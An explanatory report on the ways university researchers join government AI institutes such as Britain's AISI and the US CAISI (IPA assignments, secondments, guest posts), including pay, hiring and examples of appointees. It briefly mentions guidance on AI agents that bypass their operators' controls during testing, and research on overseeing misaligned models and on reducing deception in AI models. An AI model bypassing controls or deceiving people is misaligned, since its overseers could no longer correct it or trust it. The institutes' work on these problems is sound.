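# University Researchers on Temporary or Joint Appointment in Government AI Bodies

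## What are these arrangements, and why do government AI bodies use them?

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the British government, announced in its first progress report that Yarin Gal would become its research director. Gal led a machine-learning group at Oxford and remained an associate professor there while he worked for the government.

University researchers can work for a government in several ways while keeping their university jobs. They may move to the government for a year or two, split each week between the two employers, or work for the government a few days a month. Such arrangements are much older than the current interest in AI; the US law behind the best-known one dates from 1970. They matter to AI policy now because several governments run bodies that test the most capable models, and few people know how to do that work.

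### What an AI institute does

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and so deals constantly with the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of its work is testing, both before and after release. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders get a model before the developer releases it and measure, for instance, how far it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A model may fail at a task that it could manage with a better prompt or the right software, so testers put a good deal of effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities through prompting, tools or further training. This uses a lot of compute, the processing power needed to train, run or test AI models. Institutes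 also write guidance. The US institute recently joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Some institutes also do research, for example on how to oversee a model whose aims differ somewhat from its operators', and institutes advise ministers. According to *Director AISI*, the Civil Service's 2026 advert for a new head of the British institute, the director must be able to make consequential decisions under time pressure when the evidence is incomplete.

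The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of Gal's taskforce and sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has about 200 staff. More than 100 of them are technical, and the institute calls them the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. It puts its funding at £66 million a year. As its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November 2026.

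The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but an executive order has since required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The old abbreviation, CAISI, remains common. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its official tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of foreign models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a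 director and dismissed that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

These two belong to an international network with eight other members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Germany will probably be next. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes four cities competing to host it. Saarbrücken's bid rests on its cluster of AI and computer science research, which is some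 indication that people expect the institute to work closely with universities.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this voluntary system proved in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, and by October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Because its access is voluntary, AISI depends heavily on developers finding its work useful, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset.

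### The arrangements compared

The main American arrangement is the IPA assignment, a temporary placement in a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The agency, the home institution and the person all agree to it, and the agency and the institution settle how to split the person's pay, which is called cost-sharing. Universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend people this way, but companies cannot. The National Science Foundation, which funds a large part of US university research, has relied on such visitors for decades and calls them rotators. They serve a limited term and then return to their universities.

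Elsewhere the usual term is secondment, a temporary move to another employer by someone who keeps their original job and returns to it. In 2023 the taskforce took on two secondees, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had co-founded.

A sabbatical is research leave that a university grants its staff, traditionally every seventh year. Researchers can often spend it at a government laboratory. The leave is usually paid, but it gives them no official standing in government, so those who want to do more than advise also need a government appointment.

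Visiting or guest researchers work at the institute under an agreement without joining its staff. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs and collaborations with nonprofits. Gal had what is usually called a joint appointment, splitting his working time between posts at a university and a government body. Paid advisers have the loosest tie. In the United States they are often special government employees, advisers or experts whom an agency appoints for no more than 130 days a year under lighter ethics rules than those for regular staff. In Britain they can work under a consulting contract, which the AI Security Institute mentions alongside secondments on its careers page.

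| Arrangement | Who employs the person | Who pays | How long it lasts | Can the person take decisions for the government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment (US) | Usually the university; sometimes the agency, on a temporary appointment | Agency and university, in shares that they negotiate | Up to two years, with a possible extension to four | Yes, if the agency gives them a post with that authority |
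| Secondment | The home institution | Either side; often the government reimburses the home institution | A fixed term, commonly months to two years | Sometimes; the agreement settles it |
| Sabbatical | The university | The university, often at reduced pay for a longer leave | A term to a year | Only with a separate government appointment |
| Visiting or guest researcher | The university | Usually the university or a grant | Months to a few years | No |
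| Part-time joint appointment | Both | Each side for its share of the time | Fixed-term or open-ended | Yes, within the government post |
| Paid adviser | The government for a US special government employee; nobody in particular for a consultant | The government | Short spells; at most 130 days a year for a special government employee | Usually advice only |

Appointments often combine rows. A US professor might use a sabbatical to free up the year and an IPA assignment to gain the authority of a federal post. Government staff also take up university posts. Jade Leung, who helped build AISI and was its chief technology officer, left her full-time government roles in September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would take up a part-time visiting fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

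The last column usually gets too little attention. A guest researcher can design a test, run it and write up the result, but somebody else has to decide whether the result is serious enough to take to a minister. If nobody on the permanent staff understands the test well enough to judge, the institute has gained extra labour but not much judgment. A research director with a joint appointment can make that decision, but only on days when the university doesn't need them.

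### Pay and hiring

The simplest reason governments borrow professors is that they struggle to hire anyone else with the right skills. When the taskforce's chair arrived at its parent department in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce said its team had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, though it described these researchers as some of the hardest people in the world to hire.

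Pay is a large part of the difficulty. In 2025, the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal staff, was capped at $195,200, and the Executive Schedule, for top officials, at $250,600. Bonuses cannot lift a General Schedule employee above $250,600, although the federal personnel office can make exceptions for posts it deems critical, according to Mahmood (2026) in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration. In Britain, the government offered up to £163,000 for one very senior post (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salaries of its technical staff, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri still place its pay below the private sector's.

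Frontier developers pay far more. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff in 2025. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, citing the Guardian's report of the company accounts, puts their average pay at just under £791,000 in salary and a little over £1.5 million in stock. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the total at about $3.1 million, up from about $1.47 million a year earlier. These figures should be read with some caution because the average includes sales and government-affairs staff as well as researchers, and the stock figure is an accounting cost for shares that employees cannot freely sell. Even so, the average salary alone is nearly five times what the Cabinet Office was offering its AI director.

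Pay at Anthropic follows a similar pattern. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports from a company filing that Anthropic spends about $322,000 per employee per quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock, and warns that this overstates average pay. In 2026 US visa filings, base salaries for its technical staff, which exclude stock, ranged from $133,952 to $1.38 million, according to Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*, which cites Business Insider. The bottom of that range is well within the federal pay scale, but the top exceeds it even before stock is counted.

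Professors' pay is much closer to what government offers. Salaries at American research universities are mostly in the low six figures, and most British professors earn well under £163,000. An academic on loan can often keep the university salary, with the government covering some or all of it, so the move need not mean a pay cut. Mahmood also notes that AI experts from industry who become federal officials generally have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, a problem professors may avoid if they own none.

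Government hiring is also slow. AI specialists are used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The average US federal hire has taken around 100 days in recent years. Congress has let agencies skip some of the procedure through direct-hire authority, which covers technical AI roles until 2028. Mahmood argues, however, that this mostly speeds up choosing among candidates, and that finding suitable ones is harder. An IPA assignment avoids competitive hiring because it is an agreement with the person's existing employer.

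British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the Commission, which enforces the rule, may grant exceptions. From 2024 it worked with AISI on "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people within agreed limits on role type and selection method. It later increased the allowance. AISI still puts technical applicants through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Some posts also require security vetting, and the highest level usually calls for ten or more years of UK residence, which is awkward in a field that recruits internationally.

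### The appeal and the doubts

Besides easing the problems of money and speed, university researchers offer governments technical expertise from outside the companies under assessment. Governments do recruit from those companies to some extent. Leung came to the taskforce from OpenAI, and others on the early team had worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But the taskforce justified its existence by saying that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise the companies would be marking their own homework. A tester who used to work for a developer, holds its shares or hopes to go back fits that role less comfortably.

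University researchers also tend to care about more than pay. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes the taskforce's second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." That pitch is more likely to persuade people who have already passed up an industry salary.

Mahmood, by contrast, wants the whole federal government to have an exchange programme like the Pentagon's, which brings in company staff for limited terms, because AI talent is so concentrated in the private sector. The disagreement is over whether an institute loses more by using testers who have never worked inside a frontier developer than it gains from their independence.

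Some of an institute's work will suit a professor very well and some of it hardly at all. In its recruitment notice, CAISI asks for software engineers and specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as measurement scientists. AISI tells applicants that it wants people who drop work that doesn't affect decisions, whereas universities reward staying with a question for years.

Another worry is that academics who have never worked for an AI developer have normally never helped train a frontier model, because training one costs far more than a university can afford. This inexperience could matter a good deal in elicitation, where a tester has to guess what a model might do under better conditions, and perhaps much less in designing an experiment or checking its statistics.

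Academic careers depend on publication, which a government institute may restrict. Its findings may concern unreleased models or techniques that would help an attacker, and it may require pre-publication review, in which the employer checks a paper before the author may publish it. AISI advertises opportunities to publish. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, so an academic who spent this year there could have little to show a promotion committee.

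Finally, professors may be less independent than supporters of these appointments assume. AI companies fund university researchers with money, compute, access to data and paid work. A professor whose laboratory relies on a developer's compute has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, much like a former employee who still holds shares in it.

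## How does a US university researcher join a federal AI body without leaving the university?

The three main ways for a professor to work at the US institute and then return to the university are an IPA assignment, a post as a special government employee, and a guest researcher agreement with NIST. Only an IPA assignment lets a professor lead federal work full time for a year or more.

### A law meant for states and cities

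Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) because it had created a series of social programmes that states and cities had to run, and it doubted that they had the staff to run them well. The Act provided grants and training, and set up a "mobility program" that let federal agencies lend employees to states, cities and universities, and borrow people from them. According to *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a law review article from Stanford, early federal assignees designed job classification systems, trained legislators, carried out archaeological research and built bridges. Wyoming declared an IPA Day in 1974 to mark their contribution.

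After 1975 the main direction of assignments reversed, and most brought academics into federal agencies. By the late 1980s academics made up nearly nine in ten of the people coming into federal agencies under the Act. Congress ended the Act's grants in 1981 but kept the mobility programme. It had already opened the programme to tribal organisations and some nonprofits, and it added federally funded research centres in 1994.

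Cui and colleagues attribute the change to pressure on federal staffing, though they don't claim that this explains the timing. Federal spending nearly quadrupled in real terms between 1970 and 2020, but the civilian workforce hardly grew because Congress and successive presidents kept tight limits on headcount. Assignments offer a way round those limits because an agency does not need an authorised post to take on an assignee, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). The Partnership, a nonprofit, ran a programme of such placements from 2021 to 2023.

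As early as 1977, a government task force warned that assignments could look like a way to evade staffing ceilings, and like "a buddy-buddy system". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, also lists circumventing personnel ceilings among the improper uses of an assignment in its guidance for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Yet freedom from the ceilings is a large part of the appeal of these assignments, especially for an office as small as CAISI, the US institute.

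### Eligibility and the three-party agreement

The rules are in part 334 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). A university employee qualifies after at least 90 days in a career position at an accredited US college or university. Tenured and tenure-track professors meet this test. Graduate students, who do much of the hands-on work in machine-learning laboratories, do not, because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants or in similar temporary jobs. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who joined the British government partway through a PhD, could not have joined a US agency this way. It is unclear whether postdoctoral researchers on short contracts qualify, because the regulation does not define a career position.

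Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, the head of a federal agency may arrange an assignment for a professor if the professor and the university agree. The work must concern both the agency and the university, and the agency head must judge that it will benefit both. All three parties must sign a written agreement before the assignment begins. The Office of Personnel Management wants the agreement to cover the duties, goals, supervisor, leave arrangements and split of costs, as well as how the professor will use any new skills after returning to the university.

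An assignment usually starts with someone at the agency who already knows the professor. Agencies do not advertise these placements on the federal jobs site, and the Partnership says both sides rely on personal networks, with cold emails and social media as alternatives. The agency writes a job description and gives the role a federal grade, even if it will not pay the professor. The professor also needs permission to be away. The Partnership advises telling a supervisor at once, working with the office that handles sabbaticals, and planning teaching cover for several semesters before and after the placement. It also suggests discussing money only after everyone has agreed on what the job is.

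The standard form for the assignment is the OF-69, though many agencies have their own version. The professor signs first, then the university, then the hiring office. The university signs in a box marked for a state or local government, which is left over from the Act's original purpose. The process is slow because a single copy then goes to human resources, finance and the ethics office in turn. OPM does not have to approve anything.

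Some roles also require a security clearance. Most candidates don't have one, so the Partnership recommends checking at the start that the agency can get one for them. Clearance may be less of an obstacle at CAISI than elsewhere in national security because CAISI's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, though it also works closely with the intelligence agencies.

An assignment runs for up to two years and can be extended to four. After four continuous years, the professor must return to the university for at least 12 months before starting another. Assignments separated by 60 days or less count as continuous. Either institution may end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible. It ends automatically if the university no longer employs the professor, so an assistant professor who is denied tenure could lose both jobs at once.

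A professor on assignment to a federal agency has no service obligation unless the agency pays for moving or living expenses. In that case, the professor must stay for a year, or for the whole assignment if it is shorter, or repay those expenses. By contrast, a federal employee assigned to a university must return to government for as long as the assignment lasted, or repay its costs other than pay and benefits. OPM also advises that the agreement guarantee the professor's old job or a comparable one. This guarantee is worth having in writing at an institute that has changed directors as often as CAISI.

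OPM expects the parties to amend the agreement if the professor's duties or supervisor change significantly. This could matter at CAISI, because two former officials told the Associated Press, in the November 2026 story carried by ABC News, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A professor who had agreed to do measurement science under a NIST supervisor would have good reason to ask for new terms.

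### Detail or appointment

The agency and the university also have to choose between two arrangements under the U.S. Code. The agency can give the professor a temporary federal appointment without the usual competition, or take the professor "on detail" while the university remains the employer.

Appointees become federal employees for nearly all purposes and earn a federal salary, normally starting at the bottom of the pay range for their grade. They are not covered by the federal retirement and life insurance programs, and can join the federal health program only if the appointment makes them lose their university coverage. The Partnership's guidebook describes more generous benefits, but the statute takes precedence.

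Most assignees go on detail, which means they stay on the university payroll and keep the university's health insurance and leave benefits. If the agency puts a detailee into an established, graded post that pays more than the university does, the agency has to make up the difference. Detail is the obvious choice for a well-paid professor, since a federal salary could be much lower.

The choice between a detail and an appointment may also affect what the professor can decide. OPM lets both detailees and appointees lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but neither may rate, discipline or reward federal staff. According to the Partnership, detailees also cannot sign official documents or issue grants or policies, while appointees can make financial decisions and fill any post. However, an agency needs special permission from OPM to appoint an assignee to the Senior Executive Service,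 the corps of top federal managers, and some posts in the Service are closed to assignees.

Agencies have not always kept to these limits. In 2021 the Justice Department took Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor, on detail as principal deputy head of its Civil Rights Division. She ran the division while the nominee to lead it awaited Senate confirmation. According to Cui and colleagues, she wrote to the Arizona Senate in her official capacity about possible civil rights violations, and she was the department's top official on a complaint it filed in court. A professor on detail to CAISI could probably also approve a test report if the institute's leaders wanted. A cautious agency lawyer might still prefer an appointment to a detail for anyone whose signature could end up in a dispute with a developer.

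### Splitting the bill

The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost of an assignment. OPM says the institution that benefits more should pay more. The agency has usually asked for the professor, so the Partnership assumes that the agency benefits more. It reports that assignments for which the agency pays nothing are exceptionally rare. Foundations sometimes cover part of the cost, which has led to a Senate inquiry into outside influence.

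Many US professors have nine-month contracts and earn their summer pay from research grants, but a federal post runs all year, so the parties convert the salary to a twelve-month figure. In the example below, every number is invented. A professor of computer science earns $180,000 for nine months, benefits cost 30% of salary, and the agency agrees to pay 80% of the total.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
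|---|---|---|
| Nine-month salary | Given | $180,000 |
| Monthly salary | $180,000 ÷ 9 | $20,000 |
| Twelve-month salary | $20,000 × 12 | $240,000 |
| Benefits | 30% of $240,000 | $72,000 |
| Total cost for a year | $240,000 + $72,000 | $312,000 |
| Agency's share | 80% of $312,000 | $249,600 |
| University's share | 20% of $312,000 | $62,400 |

On detail, the university keeps paying the professor and bills the agency $249,600. The university also saves money, because it spends $62,400 instead of the $234,000 it would have spent on nine months of salary and benefits. If it hires someone to cover the teaching for $60,000, it still saves $111,600. Its losses are harder to measure in dollars, and include supervision for the professor's students and any new grants the professor would have won that year.

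The professor also earns more on detail than in a General Schedule appointment, which could have paid at most $195,200 under the 2025 cap, or $44,800 less than the converted salary. OPM allows agencies to count some consulting income as academic pay if the professor has to give up the consulting for the assignment. If this professor earned $20,000 a year from such work, the agency could treat the annual pay as $260,000 before adding benefits.

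One such professor would take about 2.5% of CAISI's $10 million budget, so about 40 would use it up. OPM also allows part-time and intermittent assignments. At half time, the same professor would cost the agency $124,800 a year, and the university would keep half of the professor's time for teaching and students.

### Professors who are not US citizens

Many machine-learning researchers at American universities are foreign nationals. The regulation does not require assignees to be US citizens, but agencies can set their own citizenship rules. The NSF's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments* page, for example, limits details from outside organisations to US citizens. At NIST, staff jobs and fixed-term federal posts require citizenship, so a foreign professor probably could not join by appointment. It is unclear whether NIST would accept one on detail.

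Cui and colleagues want agencies to use assignments more boldly to bring in technically skilled people living in the United States on temporary visas. They argue, mainly on practical grounds, that the government is short of experts and that many of the available experts are not citizens. The case against this is stronger at an AI institute than at most agencies, because institute staff may handle unreleased models and information about how to attack them. Still, a blanket ban would exclude people whom the developers themselves are willing to employ.

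### Four uses, and the ones an AI institute needs

Cui and colleagues divide half a century of assignments into four uses. Localism, the original use, sends federal staff to help state, local or tribal governments. Staffing brings academics and nonprofit employees into ordinary agency roles. Leadership puts them in senior positions, often while a new administration waits for the Senate to confirm its appointees. Projects are narrower and often part-time, such as the tax agency's research programme in which outside scholars analyse confidential tax data.

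An AI institute has the clearest need for staffing. A developer that offers a model for pre-deployment testing wants results before its release date, so testers have to be available when the model arrives. Someone who works one day a week is of limited use for this. Staffing also suits young organisations. The Obama administration's "nudge unit", a team that applied behavioural science to policy, started out entirely with people on IPA assignments because Congress had not yet funded it. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a biomedical funder, also filled many of its early posts this way. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, about half the staff are on IPA assignments, so a technical agency can work this way for the long term.

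Project assignments would fit the slower part of CAISI's programme. Its December 2025 call for experts, published by NIST, listed tasks including checking benchmarks for statistical validity, studying the use of language models to grade other models' answers, and writing a technical report on how to estimate uncertainty in test results. A statistician could do much of this in one or two days a week. In the tax programme, the agency gets analysis and the scholars get data they could not otherwise see. CAISI might similarly offer access to results from tests of unreleased models, which few academics see.

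Localism currently plays little role. Cui and colleagues think it could return in fields, such as AI, where the federal government builds up more expertise than the states have. CAISI could then lend testers to a state regulator, though its present budget wouldn't allow it to lend many.

The documented AI case is that of a senior official, Lynne Parker, a computer science professor at the University of Tennessee. On an IPA assignment, she served as deputy chief technology officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated AI research policy across federal agencies. Cui and colleagues credit her with recommendations on how to give more researchers access to computing power and data, and with contributing to the government's 2019 strategic plan for AI research. She announced her departure in August 2022. If she was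 on assignment from the time of the 2019 plan until then, she must have stayed well past the initial two-year term and needed an extension.

Parker's case shows that a professor can lead a federal AI office for years, under presidents of both parties, while remaining a university employee. It is weaker evidence about an institute like CAISI, because her office coordinated policy and did not test models. She didn't have to judge whether a developer's product was dangerous or handle a company's secrets before a launch. Gil Alterovitz, the first director of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, also appears to have come on an assignment, though Cui and colleagues infer this from his having remained a professor.

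### Special government employees

A researcher can hold a federal post, paid or unpaid, as a special government employee for up to 130 days a year. That is about two and a half days a week, or six months of full-time work. Federal law doesn't require the university to sign anything, and the university can keep paying the researcher because the ban on outside pay for government work doesn't apply to special government employees.

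This makes the arrangement quicker and simpler than an IPA assignment, because the university doesn't have to share costs with the agency or recover a salary from it. But American universities commonly let professors spend only about one day a week on outside work, far less than 130 days a year, so anyone who wanted to use the full allowance would have to negotiate leave or a smaller teaching load.

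An institute could use special government employees to review a test's design or challenge its conclusions before they reach a senior official. As federal employees, they are subject to the criminal law against disclosing trade secrets, as IPA assignees are, so it is easier to show them a developer's unreleased model. Special government employees are much less suited to running a testing team, because a professor who used up the 130 days by early summer could not return to help with a model that arrived in the autumn unless the agency found another legal basis for the work.

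### Guest researchers at NIST

NIST has long brought outside scientists into its laboratories as "associates", a group that includes guest researchers, students, postdoctoral fellows and contractors. NIST does not count them as federal employees, and they do not work exclusively on its official tasks. A professor who wants to become a guest researcher only has to find NIST staff who want to work on the same problem.

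NIST's guest researcher terms suit open science much better than frontier testing. The programme for US citizens has no provision for keeping results confidential, so the results are available to the public, according to NIST's *Guest Researchers*. NIST's standard agreement bars guest researchers from projects that could involve another organisation's trade secrets, unless NIST approves an explicit exception. The same restriction covers work under a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and a company. Another version of the agreement also requires publications to follow NIST's policies.

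An unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic is close to a textbook trade secret, so by default a guest researcher could not take part in testing such models, the work for which CAISI is best known. An exception is possible, but somebody at NIST would have to justify it, and the developer might object. Without an exception, a guest could still help CAISI test models that anyone can download. NIST's CAISI page lists an assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A guest could also help with statistical methods that the institute intended to publish anyway.

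Foreign researchers can join NIST through a separate programme if one of its own researchers agrees to sponsor the work, and they can remain employed by their home institution. This route looked much less secure in February 2026. Physics Today reported in *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) that researchers had learned NIST was going to limit non-citizens to three years, including time already served. A laboratory director confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, but staff did not receive a written version for some time.

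The limit would have affected NIST's international guest researchers, who made up about 500 of its nearly 6,000 scientists, staff and research associates, a government official told the Boulder Reporting Lab (*At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears*, 2026). At least half of them were probably graduate students or postdocs. On 6 March, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told researchers by email that there was no ban on any nationality and no mandatory time limit, according to the Boulder Reporting Lab. The episode was not specific to AI, but a foreign professor considering a sabbatical at NIST would probably remember it.

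### What CAISI offered, and who has come

CAISI's December 2025 call for experts is the best public evidence of how it wants to bring people in. The call listed guest researcher arrangements among its examples of ways to get involved, but not IPA assignments or special government employee appointments. CAISI may still use those routes, but a professor reading the call would not have learned about the one that best fits an academic's needs. Those interested could fill in a short form. The call also offered flexible hours and offices in Washington and San Francisco, so a professor at Berkeley or Stanford could work for CAISI without moving.

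A professor might take an ordinary federal job while on unpaid leave. The university would have no formal role, and the right to return would depend on its leave policy. In *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, an advert for a job on one of its testing teams, CAISI gives NIST's severe shortage of candidates for such work as the reason for using direct-hire authority. The duties include developing new evaluations, running machine-learning experiments and briefing officials. Applicants may submit a CV of no more than two pages and must disclose their finances confidentially.

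Few of NIST's other openings suit an AI specialist. Of the nearly 60 associate positions it was listing in autumn 2026, most were in chemistry, materials science and biology, three concerned the statistics or evaluation of AI, and none had CAISI in its title.

Neither CAISI nor NIST has published a count of CAISI's IPA assignees, special government employees or guest researchers, so there are no public figures for how many university researchers have joined it by these routes. The estimate of 500 international guests covers all of NIST, which also works on subjects such as atomic clocks and building materials. CAISI's acting director, Arvind Raman, was dean of engineering at Purdue before he joined the Commerce Department, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). But he oversees CAISI because he heads its parent agency, so he is not an example of a professor on loan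 to it.

The gap in information about IPA assignments exists because agencies no longer have to send every agreement to OPM, as they did until 1997. They now keep the agreements themselves and give OPM only what it requests. Cui and colleagues had to get some of their data through freedom of information requests, which turned up more than 170 assignments for 2022, mostly at five agencies. A list from the White House science office showed 32 over about nineteen months. Since NIST has to keep a copy of every agreement it signs, a similar request could establish how many professors have come to CAISI on assignment, which universities sent them, and who paid.

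## How do AI institutes outside the United States bring in university researchers?

Britain has no equivalent of the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which sets standard terms for lending professors to the government. The British government made a separate arrangement with each academic it recruited to help build its AI institute. Singapore turned a university research centre into its national institute, Canada funds professors through a research charity, and South Korea appointed a professor as its institute's first director. The European Union relies partly on a panel of outside scientists.

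### The British professors

Yarin Gal, who kept his Oxford post when he became research director of the UK AI taskforce in September 2023, was the first. He is known for work on Bayesian deep learning, which lets neural networks estimate how uncertain their answers are. He was also a tutorial fellow, meaning he taught undergraduates at an Oxford college, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. He was appointed eight weeks before the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, so he had to help set up a research programme while the team was preparing the demonstrations that opened the summit.

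David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a smaller role. He led a group there working on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. The Frontier AI Taskforce brought him in to help decide what it should research in the run-up to the summit. In February 2024, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in its third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), that Krueger was leaving after six months to return to academic work and to advocacy on AI safety. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had named as a research director in October 2023, stepped back at the same time, partly to concentrate on her other projects.

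The same report introduced Chris Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as a research director. His college, Wadham, had already announced this on 23 January in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). He came to lead the work on societal impacts, which covers how dealing with AI systems affects people and what they use those systems for at work and at home. His Oxford group studies how people learn and make decisions, and uses neural networks as models of both. This research is unusually close to his new job, since a study of whether a chatbot changes people's minds is a psychology experiment.

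Summerfield kept his university post too. The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* page lists his professorship, his post at the institute and a research award from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. He therefore had a laboratory and a grant to manage as well as a government team. The announcements of his and Gal's appointments do not specify how many days each man had to work for the government or who paid for that time. Those terms matter most to a university deciding whether to release someone, and an American IPA agreement would have to include them.

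The third research director in early 2024, Geoffrey Irving, came from industry rather than a university. He had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI, both companies whose models the institute tests. He accepted the job in December 2023 and started in April 2024, as he recalls in Irving (2026), *Reflections on AISI*. The other two of the institute's three most senior researchers, Gal and Summerfield, were Oxford professors.

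The professors stayed for very different lengths of time. Krueger left after half a year. The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Gal as a research director in March 2025, eighteen months after he started. Summerfield was still in post in June 2026, almost two and a half years after his appointment, by which time an American professor on an IPA assignment would have needed an extension. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the doctoral student on the original team, left the civil service in August 2024, after the taskforce he had helped to start had become a permanent institute (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)).

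### The posts advertised in 2024

A few research directors were hand-picked. Everyone else applied through job adverts. The advert with the clearest published terms is the one that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran for research scientists in summer 2024. The post was temporary, for 12 to 24 months. Applicants had to be able to work at least four days a week for at least a year and spend part of each week in the Whitehall office. Total pay was £85,000 to £135,000, about half of it an allowance on top of the civil service salary.

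The four-day minimum rules out joint appointments in which a professor works for the government only a day or two a week. It would leave one day a week for a university, enough to supervise a few doctoral students but hardly enough to also teach a course. In practice the post suited researchers on leave or between university jobs.

The advert listed "loan" and "secondment" as contract types, but these mostly did not cover university staff. Loans were for civil servants, and secondments were for staff of accredited public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Universities are not in that category, so a lecturer who got the job would normally have become a temporary government employee. The advert mentioned secondment from other employers only in its section on nationality. There, AISI told applicants who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules that it might still be able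 to bring them in from their current employer or through a third organisation.

A Chinese or American academic at a British university could therefore join on secondment, while a British colleague would have gone on the government payroll. The National Science Foundation has nearly the opposite rule for details. The AI Security Institute has since gone further, and by late 2026 its *Careers* page said it could hire people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsor their visas.

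Applicants for AISI's 2024 posts had to pass a coding test within 72 hours, then a take-home test and several interviews. AISI wanted a PhD or equivalent research experience, strong programming and at least basic experience of machine learning. It said it expected to find few people who were expert in both machine learning and a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The process suited recent PhDs and postdoctoral researchers who still ran experiments, but the coding test may have been harder for professors who had spent years supervising other people's code.

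Academics who couldn't spare four days could instead work with AISI on joint projects without joining the government. These projects usually lasted four to six months, and AISI could sometimes provide money or compute. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement* page, Sergey Levine at Berkeley worked with it on reducing deception in AI models, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. The partners put the results in the public domain. More recently, AISI has also given more than £27 million in grants to over 60 teams through its Alignment Project, which companies help to fund.

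### Who leads AISI's research in late 2026

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page named Irving as chief scientist and Summerfield as research director. Irving then left, and in November the careers page listed him as "Former Chief Scientist" and Gal as "Former Research Director".

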